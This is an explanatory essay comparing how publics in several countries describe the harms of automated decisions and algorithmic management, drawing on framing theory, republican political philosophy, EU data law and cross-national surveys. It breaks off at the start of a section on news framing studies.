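# How publics in different countries describe the harms of automated decisions

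## Three descriptions of the same harm

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines a decision about a person. It may apply one simple rule or run a machine-learning model that has learned patterns from past cases. For example, a welfare office's program might compare a claimant's reported income with tax records, find a gap and send a letter demanding repayment, possibly without any official opening the file. Such systems were involved in some of the field's best-known scandals, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by averaging income, and the Dutch welfare scandal that the campaign group Liberties cites in its objections to new EU data rules.

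Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pay, monitor, rate or dismiss workers. A food-delivery app, for example, offers a courier an order at a price set by the software and records whether the courier takes it. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies* describes how refusing too often lowers workers' reputation scores and, with them, their chances to earn. The practice extends well beyond apps. The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, cited by the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2025), found that algorithmic management influences the work of 42.3% of EU workers.

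People who agree that automated decisions have done harm often disagree about what the harm is. A claimant with a false debt may say that the computer got it wrong. A courier may say that nobody at the company will explain anything, or that the pay is bad and there is no sick leave. Each complaint implies a different culprit and a different legal remedy, so it matters for policy which one is most common in a country and whether countries differ.

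### What a frame is

Researchers who study news and opinion call such a description a frame. Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable or memorable in a way that promotes a particular reading. A full frame has four parts: a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though a given text need not contain them all. In Entman's example, American reporters covering foreign news during the cold war picked out civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels as aggressors and presented US support for the other side as the remedy.

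Entman locates frames in four places: the communicator, the text, the audience and the culture. He suggests that one might even define a culture as the set of frames that most people in a group share. By that definition, asking whether countries describe automated harm differently means asking whether their people share different frames. But a frame found in one of the four places may not appear in the others. For example, a newspaper can run the same description for a year without its readers adopting it.

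### Domination, error and labour dispute

The domination frame comes from republican political philosophy, which dates back to the Roman contrast between citizen and slave and is unrelated to the American party. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit contrasts his republican account of freedom with two others. For Thomas Hobbes, people are unfree only when something blocks the option they prefer. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, and held that every option must be open, like a row of doors. Pettit agrees, but argues that people are still unfree if a doorkeeper can shut any of the doors at will, even while they are all open. He takes the same view of a slave with a kind master, and of an employee whose firm may legally fire at will, however indulgent the firm is.

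Domination in this sense is subjection to someone else's power to interfere, whether or not that person ever uses it. It comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Pettit lists several things it varies with, including how long the power lasts and how much the holder would lose by using it.

Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, applied the idea to ride-hail and food-delivery apps. On their definition, B dominates A exactly when B can interfere with A's choices and A has no control over the interference. The domination is algorithmic when an algorithm directly determines, wholly or in part, how that power operates, so that instructions can reach the worker without a human interpreting them first. They argue that software enlarges each of the powers any manager has over information, tasks, and rewards and punishments. Uber's app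 hid the destination from drivers deciding whether to accept a ride. Real-time pricing lets a company change what a worker gains by staying logged on. Customer ratings feed into rewards and removals, and some workers have lost their accounts to an algorithm with no warning and no way to appeal.

Muldoon and Raekstad hold the owners and managers responsible for the domination, rather than the software, because these people chose the system and keep it running. It follows that higher pay does not end the domination, because a company that raises pay can still cut it again. A promise to behave better does not end it either, because the company keeps the same power even if it promises to use it differently.

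Republicans disagree about how widely this applies. Muldoon and Raekstad acknowledge that Pettit himself thinks workers can have considerable control over their work under the right background conditions, such as open and competitive markets or a basic income. A courier who could move to a rival app tomorrow at no loss has less to fear from the current one. Muldoon and Raekstad treat this as a disagreement about how capitalist economies work between people who share a concept of freedom. That seems right, so the answer may vary by country, depending on whether couriers can find work elsewhere.

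The error frame relies much less on philosophy. The harm is a wrong result, such as a debt the claimant does not owe or a fraud flag on an honest driver, and the remedy is correction, compensation or a better system. Muldoon and Raekstad point out that organisations adopt algorithms for the promise of efficient, accurate and unbiased decisions. Someone who complains of an error is asking for that promise to be kept.

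In the labour-dispute frame, the harm is bad pay, conditions or status at work, and the remedy is employment law or collective bargaining. Software may cause the harm, but workers had the same kinds of grievance long before software existed, as in the dock strike of 1889.

People mix these frames. Resilience's *Gigification* (2025) quotes Shaf Hussain, a London courier who says he has "zero rights and zero protection", a labour complaint, and adds that "we are being controlled by these companies", which is closer to domination. He also likes having no human boss. Anyone sorting such statements by frame has to allow more than one label per speaker.

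### One closed account

Suppose a delivery platform closes a courier's account overnight. The courier receives a message that gives a low score as the reason and no contact for a reply. Platforms use the term "deactivation" for suspending or closing an account, which ends the worker's access to work. How people frame the harm determines what they think went wrong and what they think should happen next.

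| | Domination frame | Error frame | Labour-dispute frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the wrong? | The platform can end the courier's income under a rule the courier cannot see, contest or check | The score is false: the app counted a closed road as the courier's delay | The platform has dismissed a worker without notice, pay or a fair procedure |
| Who answers for it? | The owners and managers who chose the system and keep it running | Whoever built the scoring system or fed it bad data | The platform, as employer |
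| Who hears the complaint? | A data protection authority or a court that can open up the system; failing that, the legislature | The platform's support desk, an ombudsman or a court that can check the facts | A labour court, a labour inspectorate or, through a union, the bargaining table |
| What puts it right? | Reasons, a hearing, a reviewer who can overrule the software, and some say over the rules | A corrected score, a reopened account, compensation for lost days and a repair to the system | Reinstatement or severance pay, an employee's rights, a collective agreement on dismissals |

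Ordinary courts do not hear complaints of domination as such. A courier has to restate the complaint as a claim that a statute recognises, usually under data protection or labour law, and some of it gets lost. Muldoon and Raekstad explore a remedy that goes further than any court order. Couriers would own the platform, as in the CoopCycle federation, and decide the software's goals together. Muldoon and Raekstad concede that corporate rivals might undercut such a firm, and that its managers might come to dominate members who take no part in running it.

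### Where the frames come apart

Now suppose the score was right, because the courier did arrive late nine times and the rule allows eight. Under the error frame, the courier no longer has a complaint. Under the domination frame, the complaint is almost unchanged, because the platform wrote the rule alone, could have set the limit at five or fifteen, and gave the courier no way to find out or object. Colleagues who still have their accounts are in the same position, though they have not yet had to contest a decision.

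A claimant can also suffer a real error without much domination. This happens when a welfare office miscalculates a benefit but gives its reasons in the letter, and an independent tribunal reverses the decision within a week and orders full payment. Pettit's "tough-luck test" fits this case. Under the test, people who lose out under a law should have reason to think that they were unlucky under a system whose control they share, and no reason to suspect a will that is hostile or indifferent to them. Pettit devised the test for laws and constitutions, but it applies fairly easily to a benefits office.

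Labour rights can be separated from both. A platform could give the courier a contract, a minimum wage and sick pay while the same software kept scoring the courier in secret. Muldoon and Raekstad note that employment status and algorithmic management are separable questions. Conversely, the members of a struggling cooperative might control their own app and still earn too little.

The remedy someone wants is a poor guide to which frame they hold. Pettit's list of protections against domination includes workplace law and the right to unionise, so a courier who wants a union may be objecting to their pay or to the company's power over them. A demand for human review, the right to have a person re-examine an automated decision and change it, is just as ambiguous. Someone worried about errors will be satisfied with a reviewer who catches most of them, while someone worried about domination will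 also want a hearing and a reviewer with real authority over the outcome.

If one country's main scandal concerned welfare and another's concerned couriers, the two publics may seem to think differently only because different things have happened to them. Describing the harm as a labour dispute fits delivery work very well but hardly applies to benefits, because a welfare claimant has no employer to bargain with.

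The three frames also don't cover every complaint. Some people object to a system discriminating against women or migrants, to it collecting too much data about them, or to criminals using an app to exploit other people's labour. These complaints recur in the evidence from several countries, and a comparison has to record them separately where they appear. Filing a discrimination case under "error", for example, would hide what the people who brought it were angry about.

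### Three legal terms

Employment status is whether the law treats a person as an employee, as self-employed or as something in between. Muldoon and Raekstad point out that independent contractors go without a minimum wage, holiday pay, sick pay and protection against unfair dismissal. If the courier with the closed account counts as self-employed, the law may treat the closure as the end of a contract between two businesses rather than as a dismissal.

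Without a presumption of employment, a courier who wants an employee's rights usually has to show that the relationship is really employment, while the platform holds most of the records. A presumption shifts that burden to the platform. Once the relationship meets stated conditions, the law treats the courier as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The effect depends largely on how demanding those conditions are.

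Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity or explicit consent. Even under those two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Much of the dispute is over the word "solely". Four Uber drivers challenged their deactivation for suspected fraud, and a Dutch court found that for three of them Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention (Turki, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, 2026). Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had the information and authority to change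 the result.

The European Commission wants to loosen the article through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to the trade-union study that Turki describes, a company could then call automation necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) records that an early draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, dropped the change to the article's structure. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027, Cornelißen reports in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The existing article applies until the institutions reach a deal.

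### What surveys, news, rulings and protests can show

Surveys reach people who never sue, march or talk to a reporter, so they come closest to asking a public what it thinks. But their wording also influences the answers. In an experiment that Entman retells, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the programme certain to save 200. When it described them as deaths, 22% chose the same programme, under which 400 would die. Entman cites a similar effect in polling on AIDS, where a majority supported patients' rights if the question stressed civil liberties and mandatory testing if it stressed public health. A questionnaire that asks only whether people trust algorithms to be accurate will therefore find worries about accuracy but miss worries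 about domination, even if respondents would have raised them unprompted. Translation between languages adds further differences in the answers that have nothing to do with opinion.

News coverage shows which descriptions are in circulation and, to some extent, who put them there. Entman calls the frame in a news text "the imprint of power" because it reflects which interests competed to shape the story. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites argued about whether to fight at once or try sanctions first. They did not argue for negotiation, and the coverage kept to the same two options. Platforms, unions and ministers compete to shape stories about couriers in much the same way. Even when an article becomes a reference point for a national argument, as the Chinese magazine report on delivery riders did, readers may not adopt the journalist's frame. In *News framing*, the communication scholar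 Claes de Vreese separates frame-building (how frames emerge) from frame-setting (how media frames interact with what the audience already believes). A researcher can learn about frame-building by counting articles, but not about frame-setting.

Court rulings are better evidence of which claims the law accepts than of what people believe. Claimants and their lawyers choose the argument most likely to win under the available statutes, and the judge answers that argument. The Uber drivers argued that no human had meaningfully taken part in the decisions, because Article 22 makes that the relevant point. They may have been angrier about the accusation of fraud or the lost income, but the finding on human intervention can't show that. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* raises the question of whether anyone should have expected the GDPR, a law with consumer-oriented roots, to provide robust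 protection for workers. Workers use it anyway because it is available. The same grievance can therefore lead to quite different judgments in a country with strong data protection law and in one with strong labour courts.

Protests show what some people care about enough to lose a day's pay or risk arrest. The demands come from the people affected, or at least from their organisers, but a union that calls a strike has good reason to put pay first because it can bargain over pay. A few hundred riders outside a company's office also don't represent the whole public. An absence of protest is even harder to interpret, particularly in a workforce with many recent migrants for whom drawing attention to themselves is too risky.

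Pettit names the courts, the media and the streets as the ways people can challenge a government. These are not equally open everywhere. Where the police break up strikes, a grievance about power may appear as a lawsuit over unpaid wages or as a magazine story, and a researcher who counted only protests would conclude that nobody objected.

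## What comparative surveys find

Several research teams have put the same questions about algorithms to people in many countries. Nearly all of them measured support, trust or worry. None asked respondents to choose between unaccountable power, error and a labour dispute as the right description of a harm. This limits what the results can show about these frames, because two publics can be equally worried about different things, or worried about the same things to different degrees.

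### What people expect when governments use AI

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports the newest figures, from a 2025 survey by the organisation, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI in future would achieve each of six outcomes. The OECD counted 6 or more as confident.

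| Outcome | Share confident, OECD average |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Personal information safe from misuse | 32% |

On average, 35% of people had no confidence in any of the six outcomes, while 22% were confident of five or six.

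More people expect governments to make AI useful than to keep it fair or open. This looks a bit like the domination frame, since openness and human oversight are both ways of checking power, but the OECD asked for predictions, and someone can doubt that an agency will disclose its software without minding. The item on fair treatment is also hard to classify, because it could make one respondent think of a wrong result and another of discrimination.

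This ordering is the survey's only finding on kinds of concern, and the OECD describes it as broadly consistent across countries. Publics differ more in their overall optimism. Over 40% of people in Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Norway, Slovakia and the United Kingdom have low confidence in their government's use of AI, while South Koreans and the Swiss are notably more positive.

General trust in institutions doesn't explain these gaps. People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its AI, but high-trust countries are not reliably more optimistic than low-trust ones. Among people's views of their government, the best predictor of optimism was whether they thought it would regulate new technologies appropriately. Those who did were confident of 0.75 more outcomes out of six, on average, than otherwise similar people. This result is hard to interpret, since an optimist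 will probably say yes to both questions.

Respondents may also not have had welfare decisions in mind. The questionnaire explained AI with examples such as Alexa, Siri and online recommendations, so respondents might not have thought of a scheme as simple as Robodebt's income averaging as AI. For each outcome, up to a quarter of them gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. An earlier OECD survey, from 2024, asked more directly about welfare benefits. In that survey, 40% of respondents thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were uncertain.

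### How much of the variation lies between countries

For *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (2024), Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues surveyed Canadians in May and June 2019 and people in 15 European countries in March and April 2020, and analysed 16,911 complete responses. The questionnaire gave examples, such as an algorithm deciding whose taxes to audit or who should get a small-business loan, and said the algorithm would replace a human decision maker. It then listed eight reasons a government might do this, and respondents marked each as acceptable or unacceptable, or said they were not sure. The researchers counted "not sure" as not accepting the reason.

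People accepted an average of 4.44 of the eight reasons, and 55.6% accepted at least five. Reducing fraud against the government was acceptable to 64% of people, and making decisions faster was acceptable to 47%. The share accepting at least five ranged from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy.

That looks like a substantial difference between countries. Yet Sidhu and colleagues also report that only about 2% of the variance in support is due to differences between countries. To see how both can be true, write the score of person $i$ in country $j$ as

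$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_j$ is how far the country's average lies from it, and $e_{ij}$ is how far the person lies from the country's average. If $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the country term and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance among people within countries, the intraclass correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation in scores that lies between countries. It also equals the expected correlation between the scores of two people picked at random from the same country. A value of 0.02 means that you can predict very little about what people think from where they live.

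A small share of the variance can still mean visible gaps between country averages. If $\rho$, the share of variance that lies between countries, is 0.02, country averages have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$ times the standard deviation among all people. Suppose the 2% also holds for the yes-or-no measure of accepting at least five reasons. With 55.6% accepting, the standard deviation among people is $\sqrt{0.556 \times 0.444} \approx 0.50$, so country averages would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Among 17 samples (Belgium's two language groups were sampled separately), the highest and lowest would typically lie about 25 points apart. The actual gap between Italy and France is 23 points, roughly what a 2% share would produce. That gap matters to a minister who needs majority support, since 67% is a majority and 44% is not, but a 2% share gives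 little support to a theory that explains these views by national culture.

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that individual characteristics explain most of the variation between countries. Older, better-educated and richer people accepted more reasons, and women accepted slightly fewer. These effects are moderate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the oldest respondent would score 0.15 higher than the youngest, and the gap between men and women is 0.04. A low intraclass correlation shows that most variation is within countries, but it doesn't show that age, income, education and gender account for that variation. Most of it probably comes from things the survey did not measure.

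The same personal traits are not linked to the same views everywhere. In the OECD's 2025 data, older people were more sceptical, with 41% of those aged 50 and over having no confidence in any outcome, compared with 24% of those under 30. People may have thought of different things when asked about "algorithms" in 2020 and "AI" in 2025.

### Rankings that change with the question

*Automation scenarios* (Kaun, Larsson and Masso, 2024) reports a survey of 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden about three concrete cases of automated decisions. It was carried out in October and November 2021, and between 15% and 17% of the people approached took part. If some countries were more comfortable with automated decisions in general, the countries should rank in about the same order in each case.

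In the employment scenario, job seekers fill in a questionnaire at home and software assigns them to training programmes by score. They never meet a civil servant. In the child-welfare scenario, a municipality scores families on the risk of harm to a child, and a quarter of the predictions are wrong. In the policing scenario, police use facial recognition and online data to identify suspects, half the predictions are wrong, and officers hold a man with no criminal record for several hours. After each scenario, respondents rated three statements about it from 1 to 4. The figures below are average ratings, and higher ratings mean more favourable views.

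| Scenario | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job seekers | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Scoring risk to children | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Predictive policing | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

Each country is the most favourable towards automated decisions in one area. Estonia is the least favourable towards their use for job seekers and the most favourable in policing, so it makes little sense to call Estonians pro- or anti-automation in general.

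The gaps are also small. The largest is between Germans and Estonians on job seekers. Their scores have standard deviations of 0.60 and 0.67, so taking 0.64 as a common value gives

$$d = \frac{2.47 - 2.27}{0.64} \approx 0.3$$

The two averages are about 0.3 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen German would be more favourable than a randomly chosen Estonian about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Kaun and colleagues calculate effect sizes of 0.03 for the employment scenario and 0.01 for each of the others. If read as shares of variance, these are close to the 2% in the 16-country survey.

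The scenario seems to matter more than the country. Swedes' average rises by 0.55 points between the employment and child-welfare scenarios, while no two countries differ by more than 0.20 on any scenario. This comparison is rough because the statements differed between scenarios. People in all three countries rated the policing scenario, in which the system is no more accurate than a coin toss and someone is wrongfully arrested, above the scenario in which a job seeker never gets to see an official. That suggests errors were not their main objection, but they may simply value the crime prevention promised in the policing scenario more than faster job placement.

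Kaun and colleagues connect the rankings to the three countries' welfare systems. They suggest, for example, that Swedes favour the child-welfare scenario because Sweden has a strong tradition of children's rights, and that digital government is part of Estonia's national identity. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers developed them after seeing the results, and three countries are too few to separate the effect of a welfare system from the countries' other differences.

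Countries' rankings also change between surveys. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on Pew Research Center surveys in 25 countries. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults between January and April 2025. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The median shares were 34%, 16% and 42%. Italians, the most accepting of government algorithms in 2020, tied with Americans as the most concerned, at 50%. The French, the least accepting in 2020, were near the middle at 35%. These results may not conflict, since the surveys were five years apart, chatbots arrived in between, and "AI in daily life" isn't the same thing as a tax audit. But Italy's position differs too much between the two surveys for either ranking to serve as a general measure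 of national attitudes to automated decisions.

South Korea's results are more consistent across the two surveys. Its public was among the more positive in the OECD survey and had the smallest share of mainly concerned people in Pew's, at 16%. But only 22% were mainly excited, and 61% were equally concerned and excited.

The preference for human over algorithmic decisions seems to hold across countries. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a person or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country chose the person. A short description of the human's expertise raised that majority by 3 percentage points, and a short description of the data behind the algorithm lowered it by 11 points. This suggests that some people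 prefer human decisions because they doubt the software's accuracy, but that most who want a human aren't easily persuaded otherwise.

The finding may be less reliable than it appears. In preliminary work two years earlier, described in *Do People Like Algorithms?* (2023), Sunstein and Reisch found that their test groups were about equally divided between people and algorithms when they had no further information about either. Differences in the samples and the decisions offered probably explain much of the change.

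### Democracy and acceptance

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, looked for a political explanation of the differences between countries. They compared each country's score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10, with its average answers to survey questions about how far people accept AI, how trustworthy they think it is, and how willing they are to rely on it. The online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries was run for the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025.

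People in less democratic countries gave more favourable answers on all three measures. After controls for age, gender, education, national income and knowledge of AI, a five-point rise on the democracy index is associated with a fall of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. With these controls, the result for willingness to rely on AI is no longer statistically significant. The overall pattern remains when the researchers leave out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they use democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom.

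One proposed explanation is that people who have long lived with opaque decisions may get used to them and stop demanding reasons. If so, complaints about domination, or unaccountable power, should be rarer in less democratic countries, even where that power is greater. But the data are also consistent with other explanations. For example, people who expect little from their officials might welcome software as an improvement, which would be a complaint about domination by officials rather than by software.

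Kiss and Rosa-García warn that their result is a correlation between country averages. With 47 countries and 11 explanatory variables in the full model, it is hard to rule out other explanations. On its own, the democracy index accounts for 48.5% of the variation in average acceptance, but averaging removes all the disagreement within countries. If differences between countries made up a tenth of the variation among individuals (a generous guess, given the 2% among richer countries), the index would account for about 5% of the variation among individuals.

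### Whether translated questions measure the same thing

All these comparisons assume that a given answer means the same thing in every country. Statisticians call this measurement invariance. Suppose that each person has some underlying comfort with automated decisions, $\eta$, which a survey can't observe directly. The answer $x$ that person $i$ in country $j$ gives to an item is then

$$x_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j \eta_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

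Here $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the item responds to the underlying attitude in that country, $\tau_j$ is the answer that a person at the zero point of the attitude would give, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise. If $\lambda$ is the same in countries A and B, the difference between their average answers is

$$\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B = (\tau_A - \tau_B) + \lambda(\bar{\eta}_A - \bar{\eta}_B)$$

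Researchers want to compare the underlying attitude, $\eta$, but they observe only average answers, which also depend on the survey item's intercept, $\tau$, and loading, $\lambda$. If a translated statement sounds slightly harsher in one language, $\tau$ shifts and the averages differ even though the attitudes don't. Comparing averages therefore requires both $\lambda$ and $\tau$ to be equal across countries (scalar invariance). Equal $\lambda$ alone (metric invariance) is enough to test whether, say, age affects the attitude equally strongly in both countries.

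If the Estonian wording of the employment statements lowered every answer by only 0.2 points, that would account for the whole gap between Estonia and Germany. A shift in wording can just as easily hide a real difference. Kaun and colleagues report that answers to the three statements about each scenario are acceptably consistent within each country, which is reassuring but doesn't show that $\tau$ is equal across countries. Researchers need several items on the same attitude to test for invariance, so they can't test it with a single question like Pew's.

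Even within one language, wording can apparently reverse a result. In *What Europe Knows and Thinks About Algorithms*, Grzymek and Puntschuh (2019) describe two German surveys from 2018 by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. In January, interviewers asked people face to face whether algorithmic decisions brought more opportunities or more risks: 36% said risks and 18% said opportunities. That autumn, an online survey asked about "benefits" and "problems", and more Germans chose benefits than problems. Opinion may have shifted in between, but Grzymek and Puntschuh suspect that the wording explains much of the difference. People may accept that a technology has manageable risks, while "more problems" sounds like a reason to reject it.

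Survey organisers know about this and try to limit it. In the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a network of national research teams fields a shared questionnaire each year. Each team translates it, according to GESIS's *International Social Survey Programme*, and the German institute GESIS then publishes the harmonised data. For the 2024 round on digital societies, ISSP's *Final Source Questionnaire* (2023) requires every country to ask the questions in the same order and adds notes for translators. The notes also show how a word's meaning can change between questions. One question asks whether companies, individuals or "public authorities" should be mostly responsible for protecting personal information, and according to the note, translators might use "government" for the authorities. In the next question, on surveillance, "government" means mainly law enforcement, so respondents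 may see the same word used for two different institutions.

Interview methods also differed between countries. Pew telephoned people in Japan, South Korea and most of the European countries, interviewed them in person in India, Indonesia and Kenya, and used an online panel in Australia. People may give more agreeable answers in person than online. Researchers have also long suspected that East Asian respondents lean towards the midpoints of scales, and South Korea and Japan had the largest shares answering "equally concerned and excited", at 61% and 55%. But Germany was close behind at 53%, so real ambivalence is at least as good an explanation.

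### Surveys that come closer to the kind of wrong

In two studies, researchers came closer to asking people what they object to. Grzymek and Puntschuh analysed an autumn 2018 survey of 10,960 people aged 14 to 65 across the 28 countries then in the EU. Respondents could pick any of ten associations with the word "algorithm". The most common was "a lot of power for programmers", at 34%, ahead of "efficient decisions" (27%) and "accurate decisions" (25%). Only 11% picked "fair decisions". People who picked power for programmers also tended to pick "manipulation" and "threatening", so they probably meant it as a criticism.

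This is fairly direct evidence that many Europeans connect algorithms with somebody's power, though the share varied by country, with 42% in France and 28% in Poland. Germans more often chose "loss of control" (25%, against 15% in the EU as a whole) and "manipulation" (28% against 19%), but they also chose efficiency more often than most. These associations fall well short of a frame. "Power for programmers" points to who might be responsible but not to a remedy, and the list included no options about pay or working conditions. Also, 48% of respondents said they did not know what an algorithm was.

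Another question in the same survey asked respondents to choose between two statements. One supported being judged by algorithms because they are more objective. The other began "Algorithms might be objective, but I feel uneasy" and expressed a preference for human decisions. Across the EU, 64% chose the uneasy statement and 16% the favourable one. In each of the six largest countries, between 54% and 71% chose the uneasy statement. These respondents objected even though the statement granted that algorithms might be objective, so fear of error can't fully explain their objection. It is unclear what else they disliked, but it could be a lack of accountability or just unfamiliarity.

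Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, came closest to measuring each objection separately. In 2019 he showed 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India pairs of algorithm descriptions and asked which algorithm in each pair should be prohibited. Each person judged five pairs. The descriptions varied at random on seven features, including the risk that the respondent would lose their job, the creation of new jobs, data collection without consent, discrimination, and how hard the algorithm was to understand. Because the features were combined at random, Ehret could estimate how much each one raised or lowered the probability that a respondent would choose to prohibit an algorithm, averaged over the other features. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with an algorithm without that feature.

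| Feature | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of job loss | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Takes data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

(The Indian figure for job loss is for a somewhat high risk. The Chilean figure for data and the Chinese and Indian figures for discrimination are statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

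Economic effects shifted opinion in roughly the same direction in every country, while reactions to the other harms differed more. Germans were more inclined than Chileans, Indians or Chinese respondents to ban an algorithm for taking data without consent, and Ehret found those differences significant when he tested them directly. People in Germany, Britain and Chile also disliked opaque algorithms more than people in China and India did. Ehret suggests that people in richer countries put more weight on norms relative to jobs. Chile doesn't fit this explanation well, since its respondents cared about discrimination about as much as the British but apparently not about consent.

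Opacity and taking data without consent are close to the harms described by the domination frame, so the experiment gives some evidence that this frame resonates more in some countries than in others. It provides much less evidence about the other two frames. None of the seven features concerned wrong results, so the error frame was not tested. Losing a job to automation is an economic harm, but the third frame concerns disputes about pay, conditions or status with an employer who still wants the work done.

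The samples are a serious weakness, averaging fewer than 200 people per country, all volunteers from online panels. The Indian respondents were mostly young, urban, educated men, and there is no demographic information for the Chinese group. A difference between German and Indian volunteers may have more to do with who signs up for online studies than with their countries. The result is best treated as a hypothesis for a larger survey to test.

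### What managers report about software at work

The surveys discussed so far concern governments or algorithms in general. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Its results show what managers who use these tools on others have noticed, and workers might well answer differently.

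According to these managers, 90% of American firms have at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition covers 15 uses, from scheduling shifts to sanctioning poor performance, and includes tools that don't involve AI. This breadth helps explain why the European figure is so much higher than the European Working Conditions Survey's 42.3% of workers.

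Nearly two-thirds of managers who use such tools reported at least one concern. The most common was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong (28%), followed by being unable to follow the software's logic and inadequate protection of workers' health (27% each). Elements of all three frames appear almost equally often. The accountability item combines two of them, a wrong decision and the lack of anyone to answer for it. The survey did not include pay or employment status among the options.

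American managers commonly believe that the tools reduce bias, while European and Japanese managers more often see no effect or an increase. American managers were nonetheless the most likely to report some concern about the tools. The OECD links this to their firms' heavier use of them, especially for monitoring and evaluation. If that's right, the national difference in concern is largely due to exposure, and Japanese managers might answer more like American managers if their firms used the tools as much.

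Organizations can also frame the same data differently. The OECD stresses that nearly 90% of managers say their firms have some safeguard, such as guidelines or worker consultation. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, calls the adoption rates alarming in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* and says the findings confirm unions' long-held fears about unchecked algorithmic management.

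### How little the surveys cover outside the West

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Of these, 28.3% presented research on the United States, 8.4% on China, 6.0% on Japan, and 5.6% each on India and South Korea. Only 10.4% compared several countries. The reviewers searched with English terms, so they will have missed some work in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and the true imbalance may be smaller. "Trust" was by far the publications' most common word for people's relation to AI, appearing more than a hundred times in the average paper. This focus on trust partly explains why so few surveys include questions about power or pay.

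In the 2026 OECD report, 54% of people in South Korea think it likely that their government will regulate new technologies appropriately, up 12 points since 2023. In Japan, 44% expect public agencies to use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, up from 30% in 2021. Both publics seem to be growing more confident in their governments, but neither question is about harm from an automated decision. China and India are not OECD members, and Pew's 25 countries don't include China.

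In Pew's survey, Poushter and colleagues report that 89% of Indian adults trust their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share of any country surveyed. That figure may mean little, because fewer than half of Indian adults had heard or read even a little about AI, and about a quarter gave no answer when Pew asked whether its growing use made them concerned or excited.

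## What news coverage and protests show across countries

Journalists and protesters choose their own words, so they can raise issues that a questionnaire leaves out, such as a courier's pay or a closed account. Researchers have counted what both groups say, but the counts depend on the categories used, much as survey results depend on the questions.

### How a framing study works

In a framing study, researchers choose outlets, dates and search terms, then write a codebook that defines each frame. Trained readers, called coders, record which frames appear in each article and who voices them, so that both can be counted. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) studied one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found 2,594 articles containing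 "artificial intelligence" published between November 2020 and November 2022. Eleven coders dropped those that mentioned AI only in passing, leaving 1,588.

A search for "artificial intelligence" will miss much of the news coverage of automated decisions. Stories about Australia's Robodebt scheme or a courier's closed account, for example, may not mention the term.

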